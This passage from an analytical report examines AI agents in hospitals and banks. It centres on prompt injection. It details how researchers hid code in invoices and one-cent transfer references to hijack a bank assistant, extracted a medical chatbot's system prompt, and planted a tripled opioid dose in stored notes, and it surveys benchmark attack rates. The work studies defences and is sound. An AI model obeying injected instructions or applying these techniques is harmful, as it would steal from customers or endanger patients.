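The executives who hold back mostly argue that hospitals can't tolerate agents' errors. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine, an 11-hospital system in Chicago, told Becker's that high-stakes clinical work has an error tolerance of "essentially zero" and that agents there are "still in the first inning". He wants validation and safeguards before Northwestern expands them. It already uses agents for administration, documentation support and coding, where it can accept some mistakes. Jane Moran of Mass General Brigham similarly said that governance,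 security and monitoring have to come first, so her organisation hasn't "broadly deployed" autonomous clinical agents. Her wording doesn't rule out small trials. In October 2026 she and other technology leaders also told Bruce (2026), in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*, which uses of AI they still refuse.

Monitoring is difficult because an agent may respond differently to the same input. In *The AI investment strategy for health systems*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, Jeff Gautney, chief information officer of Rush in Chicago, said that clinicians expect IT to give the same result every time, and that AI doesn't. Tests before launch therefore reveal less about later behaviour, and Rush relies on frontline staff to notice when a tool starts to go wrong. Sudipto Srivastava of Montefiore, in New York, raised the problem of many agents running at once with nothing to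 coordinate them. He added that health systems are much better at adding technology than at removing it.

Others doubt that people can realistically check everything. In *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* (Becker's Hospital Review), Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care argued that keeping a human in the loop is neither feasible nor necessary in every case, because physicians won't check every summary and citation. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine said that people are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms and that there aren't enough of them to do it.

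This weakens the case for level 3 as a safe middle position, though it doesn't quite contradict Shelley and Moran, because Pfeffer still considers people critical where someone has to treat a patient, for example by giving fluids. If clinicians review drafts poorly, a signature on every order provides less protection than it appears to. A hospital could respond by automating trivial steps so that clinicians have more attention for the dangerous ones, or by having agents prepare fewer orders. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals is a rare attempt to go beyond level 3 with medication.

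### Agents without formal approval

These executives described the agents they know about. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, 72% of whom said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal IT approval. The survey found that 28% of organisations have agents in production and another 44% are piloting or testing them. Most (88%) expect agents to do clinical and administrative work with at least some autonomy.

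Imprivata, a digital security company, commissioned the survey. The company says it sells software that registers a hospital's agents and discovers unmanaged ones, so it benefits if hospitals believe they have many unmanaged agents. The 72% figure covers AI tools as well as agents and, like the KPMG figure for banks, doesn't measure how many organisations have granted write access.

Unapproved software can do harm without write access. Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which an Otter transcription agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. An unapproved agent working under a clinician's full login would be more dangerous because it could also alter orders.

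### Deployments by level

| Level | Deployment | What the agent can change | Who releases the change | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ChatGPT for Healthcare's Epic connection | Nothing | No change follows | OpenAI |
| 1 | Chart summaries at Advocate Health and ECU Health | Nothing | No change follows | HLTH |
| 3 | Oracle's Clinical AI Agent (physician version) | Notes, orders, billing codes | Physician approves or signs | Oracle |
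| 3 | Ask Oracle | Orders and renewals | Clinician, with a click or a spoken request | Oracle |
| 3 | Epic's AI Charting | Notes and queued orders | Clinician, after review | Epic, via Fierce Healthcare |
| 3 or 4 | Advocate Health's infusion agents | Appointments, messages to patients | Unclear | HLTH |
| 3 or 4 | Emmie | Appointments, bill payments, payment plans | Patient's request; further confirmation unclear | Epic, via Fierce Healthcare |
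| 4 | Intermountain's call-centre agents | Appointments | No staff release described | Intermountain, via Becker's Hospital Review |
| 4 | Intermountain's IT agent | Routing of IT tickets, no patient records | No staff release described | Intermountain, via Becker's Hospital Review |

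## Prompt injection through payment data, invoices and customer chats

To pay an invoice, a bank assistant has to read a document that neither the bank nor its customer wrote. If the document contains an instruction to pay a different account, the model may follow it. Security researchers have carried out this kind of attack on a real bank's assistant, although only against their own account. Newer models resist such attacks much better than older ones, but an attacker who can deliver text with a one-cent bank transfer can cheaply make many attempts.

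### Direct injection, indirect injection, jailbreaks and fraud

A prompt injection is direct if the attacker types the instructions to the agent, and indirect if the attacker places them in data that the agent reads. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the direct form as a user's attempt to override the higher-priority instructions of the system or its developer. In a bank's support chat, for example, someone might claim that a new rule lets the agent reset PINs without an identity check. In the indirect form, a customer makes an honest request, such as "pay this bill", but the bill contains the attacker's instructions. A patient's message or a referral letter can also contain instructions meant for a clinic's agent.

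A customer who tricks the assistant in her own banking app usually gains little, because she could already do most of what it can do. Direct injection is more dangerous when a support agent works under a service account that has access to every customer's records, because the person typing can then try to take someone else's money.

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as advice on laundering money. An injection, however, can succeed without asking for anything forbidden. The owner could normally ask the model to pay £1,840 to a new account, but the same payment is theft if the request comes from the invoice, so the model has to work out whose request it is.

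Ordinary fraud relies on false information. If a criminal breaks into the joiner's email and replaces the account number on the invoice, an agent that pays it has done what the owner asked, and a human bookkeeper could make the same mistake. Some frauds need only a polite request. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026), which describes the security firm's attack on its own bank's assistant, also mentions hackers who used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts. The firm suggests that asking an agent to send another user's password-reset link to a new address may sometimes be enough to take over an account.

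### Why a stranger can borrow an agent's authority

The case for taking prompt injection seriously has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To do its job, the agent has to read text that strangers wrote.
2. The model cannot reliably separate data from instructions.
3. The agent has authority over the account.
4. So a stranger can sometimes borrow that authority.

A bank can reduce the risk of prompt injection by giving its agent less to read. An assistant that moves money into savings pots can work from dates and amounts alone, so its developers can leave out payment references. But an agent that pays invoices has to read them. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 published defences and found that 34 could not support tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it has just read. These defences trusted only the user's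 prompt. Reading less is therefore a good defence for a narrow assistant, but a bank that wants a broader one has to give up this defence.

Language models can mistake data for instructions because they receive both as one sequence of text. A conventional program receives its commands and data through separate channels, but a model receives the bank's rules, the owner's request and the invoice together. Developers put markers between these parts, but the model interprets the markers along with everything else, and text in an invoice can imitate a more trusted part. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *AgentDojo* that models lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

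Models may not need a formal separation between instructions and data. People don't have one either, yet few bookkeepers would empty an account because of an instruction in an invoice, and training might give models similar judgement. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is the best evidence against the premise that models can't reliably tell instructions from data, and it makes the flat statement that they "can't tell the difference" look out of date. However, attacks on the same model still occasionally succeeded in a broader test, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. How reliable a model must be also depends on the task, because a failure rate that is fine for summarising web pages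 may be far too high for payments.

Authority is the premise that a bank controls most directly. The bank can make the agent read-only, have the customer release each payment, or enforce limits outside the model, though each of these safeguards has weaknesses. An attacker cannot get a payment from an agent that has no way to pay, but such an agent can still leak a bank statement if it can read the statement and send email. An attacker may also find that the agent has authority the bank never meant to give it, as happened in Positive Security's case.

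Even if all three premises are true, we can conclude only that theft can sometimes happen, not how often. For a theft to happen, the agent must read the injected text while it has a useful tool, the model must follow the text, and every later check must fail.

### Positive Security's attack on its own bank

The business bank that Positive Security used had introduced an assistant that could look up customer data and trigger actions. A researcher asked it to add a beneficiary and gave web-page code as the beneficiary's name. The assistant repeated the name in its reply, and the bank's web application treated the reply as part of the page. Something blocked one well-known form of attack code, but a less common form got through. The researcher had code running in the page within two minutes of first using the assistant.

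This is an old kind of web flaw called cross-site scripting (XSS). A website displays someone else's text without neutralising the code in it, and the visitor's browser runs that code as if it were the website's own. At this point the flaw threatened few people, because victims would have had to paste the code into their own chats. Indirect prompt injection could get the code into a chat without the victim pasting it.

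For the first route, an invoice, Positive Security made a PDF with white text on a white background, which a person can't see but the model reads. When a customer uploads the file and asks the assistant to add the beneficiary from it, the hidden text supplies the code as the beneficiary's name. It also includes a request to give the full name in the reply, on the pretext that such an odd name needs checking. This plausible request was less likely to set off the bank's safeguards than an order addressed openly to the AI agent.

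The second route was a bank transfer, which the victim doesn't have to open or upload. Anybody who knows an account number can send it a cent with a reference, and the assistant reads the reference when the customer asks about her transactions. European transfers limit the reference to 140 characters and forbid the brackets that web code needs, so this attack would be very unlikely to work on an ordinary banking website. The researchers used substitutes for the forbidden characters, split the code across two one-cent transfers, and included an instruction to join and decode the pieces. Restricting characters protects a system only if nothing later in the process can restore them, as the language model could here.

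Once the code ran, it loaded another program from an outside server, sent requests to the bank under the customer's login, and sent out the bank's response. In the demonstration it fetched only the user's email address. The bank had not restricted where the page could load code from, and Positive Security found no restriction on what the program could do next. The attacker had the authority of the customer's whole browser session, which may allow much more than the assistant's tools do.

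In the transfer demonstration, the researchers repeated part of the attacker's instructions in their own prompt, because they were using live banking systems and wanted to limit the number of strange transfers and refusals. They claim in their summary that a victim can trigger the attack by asking for the month's transactions. The video makes this plausible but does not quite show it, since a real victim would not repeat the attacker's instructions. The invoice attack required the victim only to upload the file and make an ordinary-sounding request. In both cases the firm attacked only its own account and moved no money out.

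According to the firm, the only additional barrier to emptying the account was multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code or an approval on a phone. It would not have protected anything that a logged-in session can read without a second check. A program inside the page can also change what the customer sees, so she might approve a payment thinking it was something else, although the demonstration didn't include this.

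Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026 and got an acknowledgement two days later, after a reminder. The bank at first said the flaw affected only the user's own account, then accepted the firm's clarification. Within two and a half hours of acknowledging the report, it said the issue should be fixed. A quick retest suggested that the page now always displayed the assistant's output as plain text. The firm published its findings on 10 August without naming the bank, so this paragraph relies on the firm's version of events.

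The bank's fix was fast and probably right for the web flaw, but it doesn't stop the model from acting on hidden text in an invoice. If the assistant can still add beneficiaries, hidden text in a PDF might cause it to add the wrong one, and the customer's approval or the second factor would have to block the change.

### Paying a bill in AgentDojo

Researchers can't attack live accounts hundreds of times, so they build simulated ones. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is a common choice. Its banking environment has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals. Pairing each task with each goal gives 144 combinations.

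In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, which the agent opens with a tool, as with the joiner's invoice. The researchers insert an instruction somewhere an outsider could realistically control. The attacker's goal might be to send as much money as possible to his own account. The model may then pay the bill, the attacker, or both. After the run, ordinary code checks the simulated account to see whether the user got what she asked for and, separately, whether the attacker did. The researchers don't use another language model to judge the result because the injected text could fool it too.

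The 2024 attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases across all of AgentDojo's environments, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the text. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weaker ones often followed the injected instruction but failed at the attacker's task, so a low attack success rate can be a sign of incompetence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo controls for this by also giving the agent the attacker's goal as a plain request, to see whether it can do the task at all.

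An attacker may want information instead of money. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) used the same banking tasks but told the agent to email out personal data it had seen while working. About 20% of attacks succeeded on most models. A request for the password alone failed on every model but one, while a request for other personal details succeeded 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is probably because safety training teaches models to guard passwords, whereas a customer might well want to send an account balance or an address. Those models are old now, but the distinction between forbidden and ordinary requests still applies.

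### When the customer is the attacker

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that arrive through the request itself. It simulates 31 financial workflows, such as loan approval and the review of cross-border payments, each with a database that the agent can change. It defines 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations, such as approving a fraudulent claim or skipping an authorisation check, and attacks each with eight techniques, for a total of 856 attacks. An attack counts as a success only if the agent's actions meet the conditions set for that weakness.

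Average attack success rates across ten models ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% for Qwen3-Max. Only 214 of the attacks were prompt injections; the rest were jailbreaks or pressure tactics such as impersonating an authority. For the two injection techniques alone, the same models' averages work out at 5.6% and 51.4%. The range is so wide that a bank's choice of model could matter more than anything it writes in the agent's instructions. By late 2026, several of these models were at least a generation behind.

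Yang and colleagues also tested three guard models, which read a request and flag it if it looks like an attack. The best detector, LLaMA Guard 4, caught 61% of attacks but also flagged 30% of legitimate requests, which a bank would wrongly refuse if it blocked everything the model flagged.

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) separates prompt injection from other ways of cheating a bank. Pai and Xian gave a bank's agent 17 tools, a database of fictional customers and 698 internal policy documents. A second model played a dishonest caller who argued, changed tactics and tried again. They did not use heavily safety-tuned models such as Claude Fable 5 as the caller because these often declined to play a fraudster, which would have made the bank's agent look safer than it was.

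The four agents handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of the 107 attacks safely. They did fairly well on prompt injection, each handling 6 to 8 of the 9 cases safely. They did worst on money mules, customers who move criminals' money through their own accounts, where each handled only 1 or 2 of 9 safely. This may be because an instruction hidden in a bank record looks out of place, while a mule asks for a normal transfer. To refuse it, the agent has to remember, for example, that the caller admitted earlier that the money belonged to someone else's payroll.

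These results are preliminary. Each agent had one try per task, and with only nine injection cases, a single failure changes the rate by 11 percentage points. A language model graded the transcripts without checking the account itself, so it could have marked a case as safe when the agent made the transfer but replied cautiously. Pai and Xian also gave the agents the relevant policy documents. When the strongest agent, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had to find them itself, its overall score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. The benchmark also doesn't include honest customers yet, so an agent that refused everyone would look better than it should.

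### Changing only the account number

Many defences try to stop the agent from calling a tool that the user's task does not need. An attacker can get around them by changing an argument in a call that the task does need. For example, when the owner asks the agent to pay the joiner, injected text can make the agent enter the wrong account number in the payment tool. This looks almost the same as fraud in which a criminal edits the invoice, except that the correct number may still be on the page.

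Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark of five attacks on tasks where the agent legitimately depends on what it reads. An attacker can change which tool the agent uses, alter an argument passed to a tool, supply a false fact that sends the agent down the wrong branch of an "if" instruction, corrupt a calculation, or abuse the user's permission for the agent to follow a document's instructions. The team tested eight defences, all on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

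Two of the stronger defences, Progent and Melon, cut the success rate of tool-switching and permission-abuse attacks to almost zero. They did not do significantly better than no defence against altered arguments, false branches and corrupted calculations. They could check whether the agent was allowed to use the payment tool, but not whether the account number was correct. Progent also completed fewer than 30% of tasks when there was no attack, which suggests that some of its security came from not carrying out tasks. A newer model would probably resist more of these attacks by itself, but the defences would still lack the information they need. For payments, that could be a list of saved payees, which fixed code outside the model can check.

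### Injection rates for current models

Developers of the leading models now publish how often prompt injection succeeds in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. Two of them use a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which tests whether instructions in untrusted content can redirect an agent. It covers coding, tool use and computer use, and the harms it tests include unauthorised financial transactions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

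| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Whose system card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Scores from the two companies' comparisons aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other, so the attacks or the settings must have differed. Opus 5 probably resists attacks better than GPT-6 Astra, but these figures don't show that it is four times as good.

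OpenAI also reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23%, so about one attack in 480 got through. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train the model and to test it, so the result may be less informative about attackers who use new methods. For direct injection, the figure is 99.99%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes a similar gap in the earlier GPT-5.6 models, with attacks through tools and outside content succeeding more often than attacks typed into the chat. For a bank, this means that text in an invoice deserves more suspicion than a customer's chat messages.

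The software around the model can change the attack success rate more than the choice of model does. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A bank that builds its own agent on the same model should check which of these safeguards it gets. The rate also depends on where the model is used. According to another VentureBeat article, an attack on the older Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. None of these numbers comes from a bank's assistant, so a bank would have to test its own to learn its rate.

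### Three hundred one-cent transfers

A low success rate offers less comfort if attempts are cheap. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells nothing about the next. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 transfers of one cent each has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300). The transfers cost €3 in total, ignoring any fees. At 0.2%, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5, 300 transfers give a 45% chance. Reaching 95% takes about 1,500 transfers, so the fivefold lower success rate raises the attacker's cost from €3 to €15.

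Published success rates show that real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula for independent attempts predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. For Opus 5, it predicts 3.0% within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%.

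The main reason is that an average rate mixes easy targets with hard ones. As an extreme example, suppose a hundred banks each use a different assistant, and one assistant falls for a certain attack every time while the others never do. The average success rate is 1%. But an attacker who picks a bank at random and sends it 300 transfers also has only a 1% chance of success, because if the first transfer fails, the other 299 will too.

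An attacker who sends a customer 300 transfers, each with an injected instruction in the payment reference, does not necessarily get 300 attempts. If the customer asks for the month's transactions once, the model reads all 300 references together, which is closer to one attempt. The attacker could instead send one transfer to each of 300 customers. But if they all use the same assistant at the same bank, an attack that fails on one customer will tend to fail on the others, while a successful one could work on many of them.

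Dependence can also help the attacker, who may learn from failures. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models trained to resist injection. Its training method cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to about 1%. But on another benchmark, where a program adapted its attacks to the target, more than 60% succeeded against an earlier specially trained model and just under 20% against the paper's own model. An attacker who opens an account at the victim's bank can refine an attack there in the same way, much as Positive Security did on its own account, and send the victim only a version that already works.

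Without such a rehearsal, the attacker risks detection with every transfer. Three hundred one-cent payments with garbled references would look odd, and Positive Security held back partly for this reason. During Positive Security's later tests, the bank's system automatically forwarded one conversation to a human agent. If each transfer had a 1% chance of working and a 2% chance of getting the sender blocked, the attacker would succeed before being blocked only about one time in three, however many transfers he was prepared to send.

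## Prompt injection through patient messages and clinical documents

Much of what a clinic's agent reads comes from outside the clinic. Patients send messages and fill in forms, other hospitals send letters, and a microphone in the consulting room picks up whatever anyone says. Any of this material can contain a prompt injection, just as an invoice can at a bank. False medical statements also often look reasonable, and they stay in the patient record for years, so a later reader may mistake an outsider's words for a colleague's.

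### How outsiders' words enter a record

| Channel | Who could write the text | What an agent might then do |
|---|---|---|
| Portal message | The patient, or anyone with her login | Draft a reply, renew a medication, move an appointment |
| Intake form | The patient, or a relative who fills it in for her | Update her allergies, medications or history |
| Referral letter | The sending clinic, or someone who forges or alters its letter | Summarise the case, prepare the tests that the letter requests |
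| Scanned document | Its author, or anyone who handled the file or paper | Copy results and diagnoses into the chart |
| Recorded speech | Anybody the microphone can hear | Draft the note and the orders |

A portal message can reach the model almost directly. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) studies software that drafts replies to patients, and its prompt puts the patient's message next to a summary of the patient's chart. The model must distinguish the clinic's statements from the patient's. If a patient writes that her physician has already agreed to a larger dose, the draft may repeat this as fact.

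A false answer on an intake form can do damage even if the form has only fixed fields. If someone enters "no allergies" and an agent copies the answer into the chart, the effect may be the same as deleting an allergy from the chart.

Staff may not notice an injection in a letter or a scan. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists invisible characters, metadata and images among the ways to hide an instruction. Printing a letter and scanning it again would remove the metadata and the invisible characters, but faint text in the image might survive.

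The risk from recorded speech depends on what the software does with the transcript. *MDwAIstScheduler* (2026) describes a system that turns a physician's speech into six kinds of chart entry, including medications, allergies and orders. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, found that adding steady background noise to clinical dialogues raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the rate of unsafe outputs. The noise was not an attack, but the result shows that a few misheard words can reverse the meaning of a note. An attacker in the room could corrupt the note just by saying something false.

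### When the patient is the attacker

Patients have less authority over their treatment than bank customers have over their money. A physician decides which drugs they may take, so an agent that prepares or places orders can do something they can't. A patient might use prompt injection to get an opioid, a sick note or an earlier appointment. If she gets a drug this way, she may also be the person it harms.

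In other cases the patient is only a victim. A former partner who still has a patient's portal password could send messages in her name. An attacker could also target many patients at once. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a user who gets a poorly secured system to list every patient with HIV, which requires only read access.

False medical content is also harder to check than a false account number. A bank can compare an account number with a list of saved payees, but no fixed list can verify a dose, because the right dose depends on the patient's kidney function, her other drugs and her physician's recent decisions.

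*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* tested this weakness in 216 simulated conversations between patients and three commercial models. In 102 of the 108 trials with an injection, the model gave the unsafe advice the attacker wanted. Some injections cited invented guidelines and meta-analyses. The models recommended drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy in 15 of 18 trials, and opioids in 33 of 36. Only one model resisted any of the injections, and it still gave the unsafe advice in 30 of its 36 trials.

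These rates are far higher than those in the system cards for current models. Newer models would probably do better, but the tests also differ. Most of the system-card tests check whether an attacker can make an agent misuse a tool, whereas here the model only had to give advice based on a false medical claim for the attack to succeed.

### A false dose in a scanned letter

Suppose the patient who takes lisinopril is on 10 mg a day. In March, her clinic scans a letter from a heart specialist. Someone has added a statement to the letter that the specialist raised the dose to 40 mg and that renewals should use the new dose.

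In April she comes in for a visit. An agent summarises her recent documents for the draft note and includes the 40 mg dose. Her physician signs the note without comparing it with the letter. The false dose now appears in the record under the physician's name, and deleting the letter would no longer remove it.

In June the patient asks for a renewal through the portal. An agent with the tools that Liu and colleagues provided would find an order for 10 mg and a more recent note that gives 40 mg. A careful model would report the conflict, but a less careful one would treat the newer dose as correct, since physicians often change doses, and prepare an order for four times what the patient takes. A check for excessive doses wouldn't stop the order because 40 mg is an ordinary dose of lisinopril. When the physician reviews the order, her own note would seem to support it.

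In the added statement, the claim that the specialist raised the dose is false information, and the sentence about future renewals is an injection. This distinction was fairly clear at the bank, but here the false information might be enough by itself. A filter that looks for instructions could remove the injection and leave the false dose in place.

An agent at level 4 (execution within preset limits) might be limited to renewing medicines at an unchanged dose. This limit would work if software compared the new order with the last physician-signed order, but would fail if the software relied on the model's summary of the current dose.

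Few people have a reason to raise someone else's dose of blood-pressure medication. But a patient who wants a sedative might be able to get one the same way, and she may be the one who hands over the letter.

### Mindgard's tests of Doctronic

Doctronic, a New York company, runs a public medical chatbot and a telehealth clinic. It also supplies the software for Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. In January 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a London security firm that sells AI testing tools, attacked the public chatbot. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes what they found.

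The researchers first got the chatbot to treat their messages as though they didn't come from a user. It then output about sixty pages of its internal instructions, including its knowledge cutoff date, June 2024. The researchers next supplied fake regulatory updates for the period after that date. The chatbot treated as fact that the authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines and that the standard starting dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid, was now 30 mg every 12 hours, three times the usual dose.

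Next, a researcher posed as a patient with chronic back pain, asked only for the standard dose, and then asked to see a physician. Before such a visit, Doctronic's software prepares a summary for the physician as a SOAP note, a standard format for recording a patient's case. The tripled dose appeared in the note as part of the AI's treatment plan, with no sign that it had come from the patient.

The false dose also outlasted the conversation. According to Mindgard, the system stores the note and adds it to the model's instructions in later sessions. An attacker could delete the first chat, start another, and find the dose already in the patient's history. The direct injection would then act as an indirect one, much like the altered letter in the lisinopril example.

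The researchers used their own test accounts, requested no prescriptions and did not interfere with real consultations. Their results therefore show that a false dose can get into a physician's briefing, but not that a physician would prescribe it. Mindgard points out that American doctors can't prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person.

Mindgard alerted Doctronic on 23 January, and an employee replied the same day that the report had gone to an internal team. Automated messages then closed the support ticket twice, the second time after Mindgard objected that the problem remained. Mindgard published its account on 3 March. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, the first news report, repeated the researchers' claim that the flaws were still there.

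### What the replies answer and leave open

Doctronic's main reply is that the Utah pilot uses a different system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said the Utah software reads medications from the patient's records and can renew only existing prescriptions. He said it also checks doses against outside databases, works from a fixed list of 190 drugs, and sends unusual cases to a physician. Pavelle told Axios that Doctronic excludes controlled substances, which include OxyContin, from all its programmes, whatever appears in a conversation or a note. Utah's AI office said it knew about such risks before the pilot began and had required several layers of safeguards, including review by physicians.

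If these replies are accurate, they answer the most alarming finding. An attacker might persuade the Utah chatbot to promise a triple dose of OxyContin, but ordinary code would stop it from ordering one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, also describes the restricted list, the exclusion of controlled substances and a first phase in which physicians review every renewal.

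It is harder to know whether the safeguards withstand an attack. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News that his firm couldn't prove or disprove that a separate version exists. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) states that several medical professionals rigorously reviewed the pilot before launch. That review is reassuring about the choice of drugs, but it does not replace having security researchers try to break the software.

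The replies are weaker on the notes. Pavelle says that in Doctronic's national service, a licensed physician reviews any prescription before authorising it. But the physician would read the altered note first, so the attack would also affect that review. Pavelle also described Mindgard's result as limited to a single session, but this doesn't address the stored note. SC Media's *Healthcare AI vulnerable to prompt injection, security experts warn* singles out these notes as the way to make a change persist.

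The fixed list can prevent a wrong drug or dose, but the right drug at the right dose may still be unsafe for a patient whose condition has changed, and that has to be judged during the conversation. The list includes blood thinners such as apixaban. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that the software ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal of these drugs and send any positive answer to a physician. A patient who wants to avoid an appointment can lie without using an injection. If the model interprets the answers, an injection might also make it overlook a warning sign, and a database of doses would not detect the mistake.

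The same memorandum recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to let it retrieve their full health records. The pilot relies on pharmacy dispensing records, which contain little free text. The clinical case for the change is strong, because laboratory results and discharge summaries can show that a drug is no longer suitable. But it would also give attackers another route to the agent, which would then read letters and notes that many other people wrote, possibly including an altered letter like the one in the lisinopril example. The memorandum doesn't discuss this risk. More agents may soon face it. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state's pilots now include other companies and that two large health systems have signed on.

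### Injections that change a diagnosis

Doctronic's defence relies on restricting what the software around the model can do. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) measured how much such restrictions help in a medical application that writes reports on hospital visits. Some of the reports state whether the patient has Covid-19.

In the original design, a single agent had every tool and received all the data. Kearns divided the work among several agents and gave each only the data and tools for its own part. Software blocked calls to any tool not on an agent's list, and a filter screened requests for phrases typical of injections. In the original, a logged-in user could also alter a prompt on its way to the server, and this attack succeeded in 59% of trials. The redesign removed that route by assembling the prompts on the server.

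Kearns then tried two other routes on both designs, using 20 attacks per route and five small, inexpensive models. Injections in a free-text field of the patient's record succeeded in 42% of trials with the original design and 25% with the redesign. For injections in the X-ray records that the software looks up for comparison, the rate fell from 31% to 10%. The redesign was also more accurate across 800 reports without an attack, at 86.5% compared with 72.5%.

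The results differ sharply by what the attacker wanted:

| Attacker's goal | Trials per design | Success, original design | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis, through a text field | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Change the diagnosis, through a looked-up record | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |

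The redesign worked well against attacks that needed a tool or data the agent no longer had. It stopped seven attempts to misuse a tool. In six of them, the model still tried to make the call, but the software blocked it. But to change a diagnosis, the model only has to write something different in a report it is supposed to write anyway. Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the Covid-19 result. Two injections worded as physicians' notes worked on all five models in both designs. The filter rejected only two of the 20 text-field attacks, both crude commands to ignore or override the rules.

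A medication renewal has the same weakness. An agent that can only renew lisinopril still has to enter a dose, so narrow permissions won't protect the patient from a false one. Kearns suggests, but has not tested, having ordinary code insert values from trusted sources after the model has finished. For a renewal, the code could copy the dose from the last signed order.

The exact percentages warrant caution because the patient records were synthetic, each attack ran once per model and design, and Kearns wrote the attacks, scored them alone and grouped them by goal after seeing the results. The original design was also unusually weak, so a well-built application would have less to gain. Larger models might resist more of the attacks, but they would still have to determine whether a sentence that looks like a physician's note is true, and in most records such sentences are true.

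### Scoring the attack routes

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, estimate the risk without running attacks. They model a hospital assistant that can reach health records and outside tools, and consider attackers who want to interfere with treatment, leak records or block access to them. For each goal they draw an attack tree, a diagram of the steps an attacker could take to reach it. They score the steps, using the easiest step's score where any one of several is enough and the hardest step's score where the attacker needs all of them.

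The scores come from CVSS, a standard system for rating software flaws. It calculates how easy a step is to exploit as

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

The four factors are how close the attacker has to get (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR), and whether another person has to do something (UI). In the model, prompt injection takes two steps. The attacker first has to control what reaches the language model, and Nagaraja and Bahsi score five ways to do this from 2.07 to 3.89. The easiest, taking over a user's computer, scores 3.89. The injection also scores 3.89, the highest value the formula allows, so the whole route gets 3.89. Adding 3.60 for impact and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10, which CVSS rates as high.

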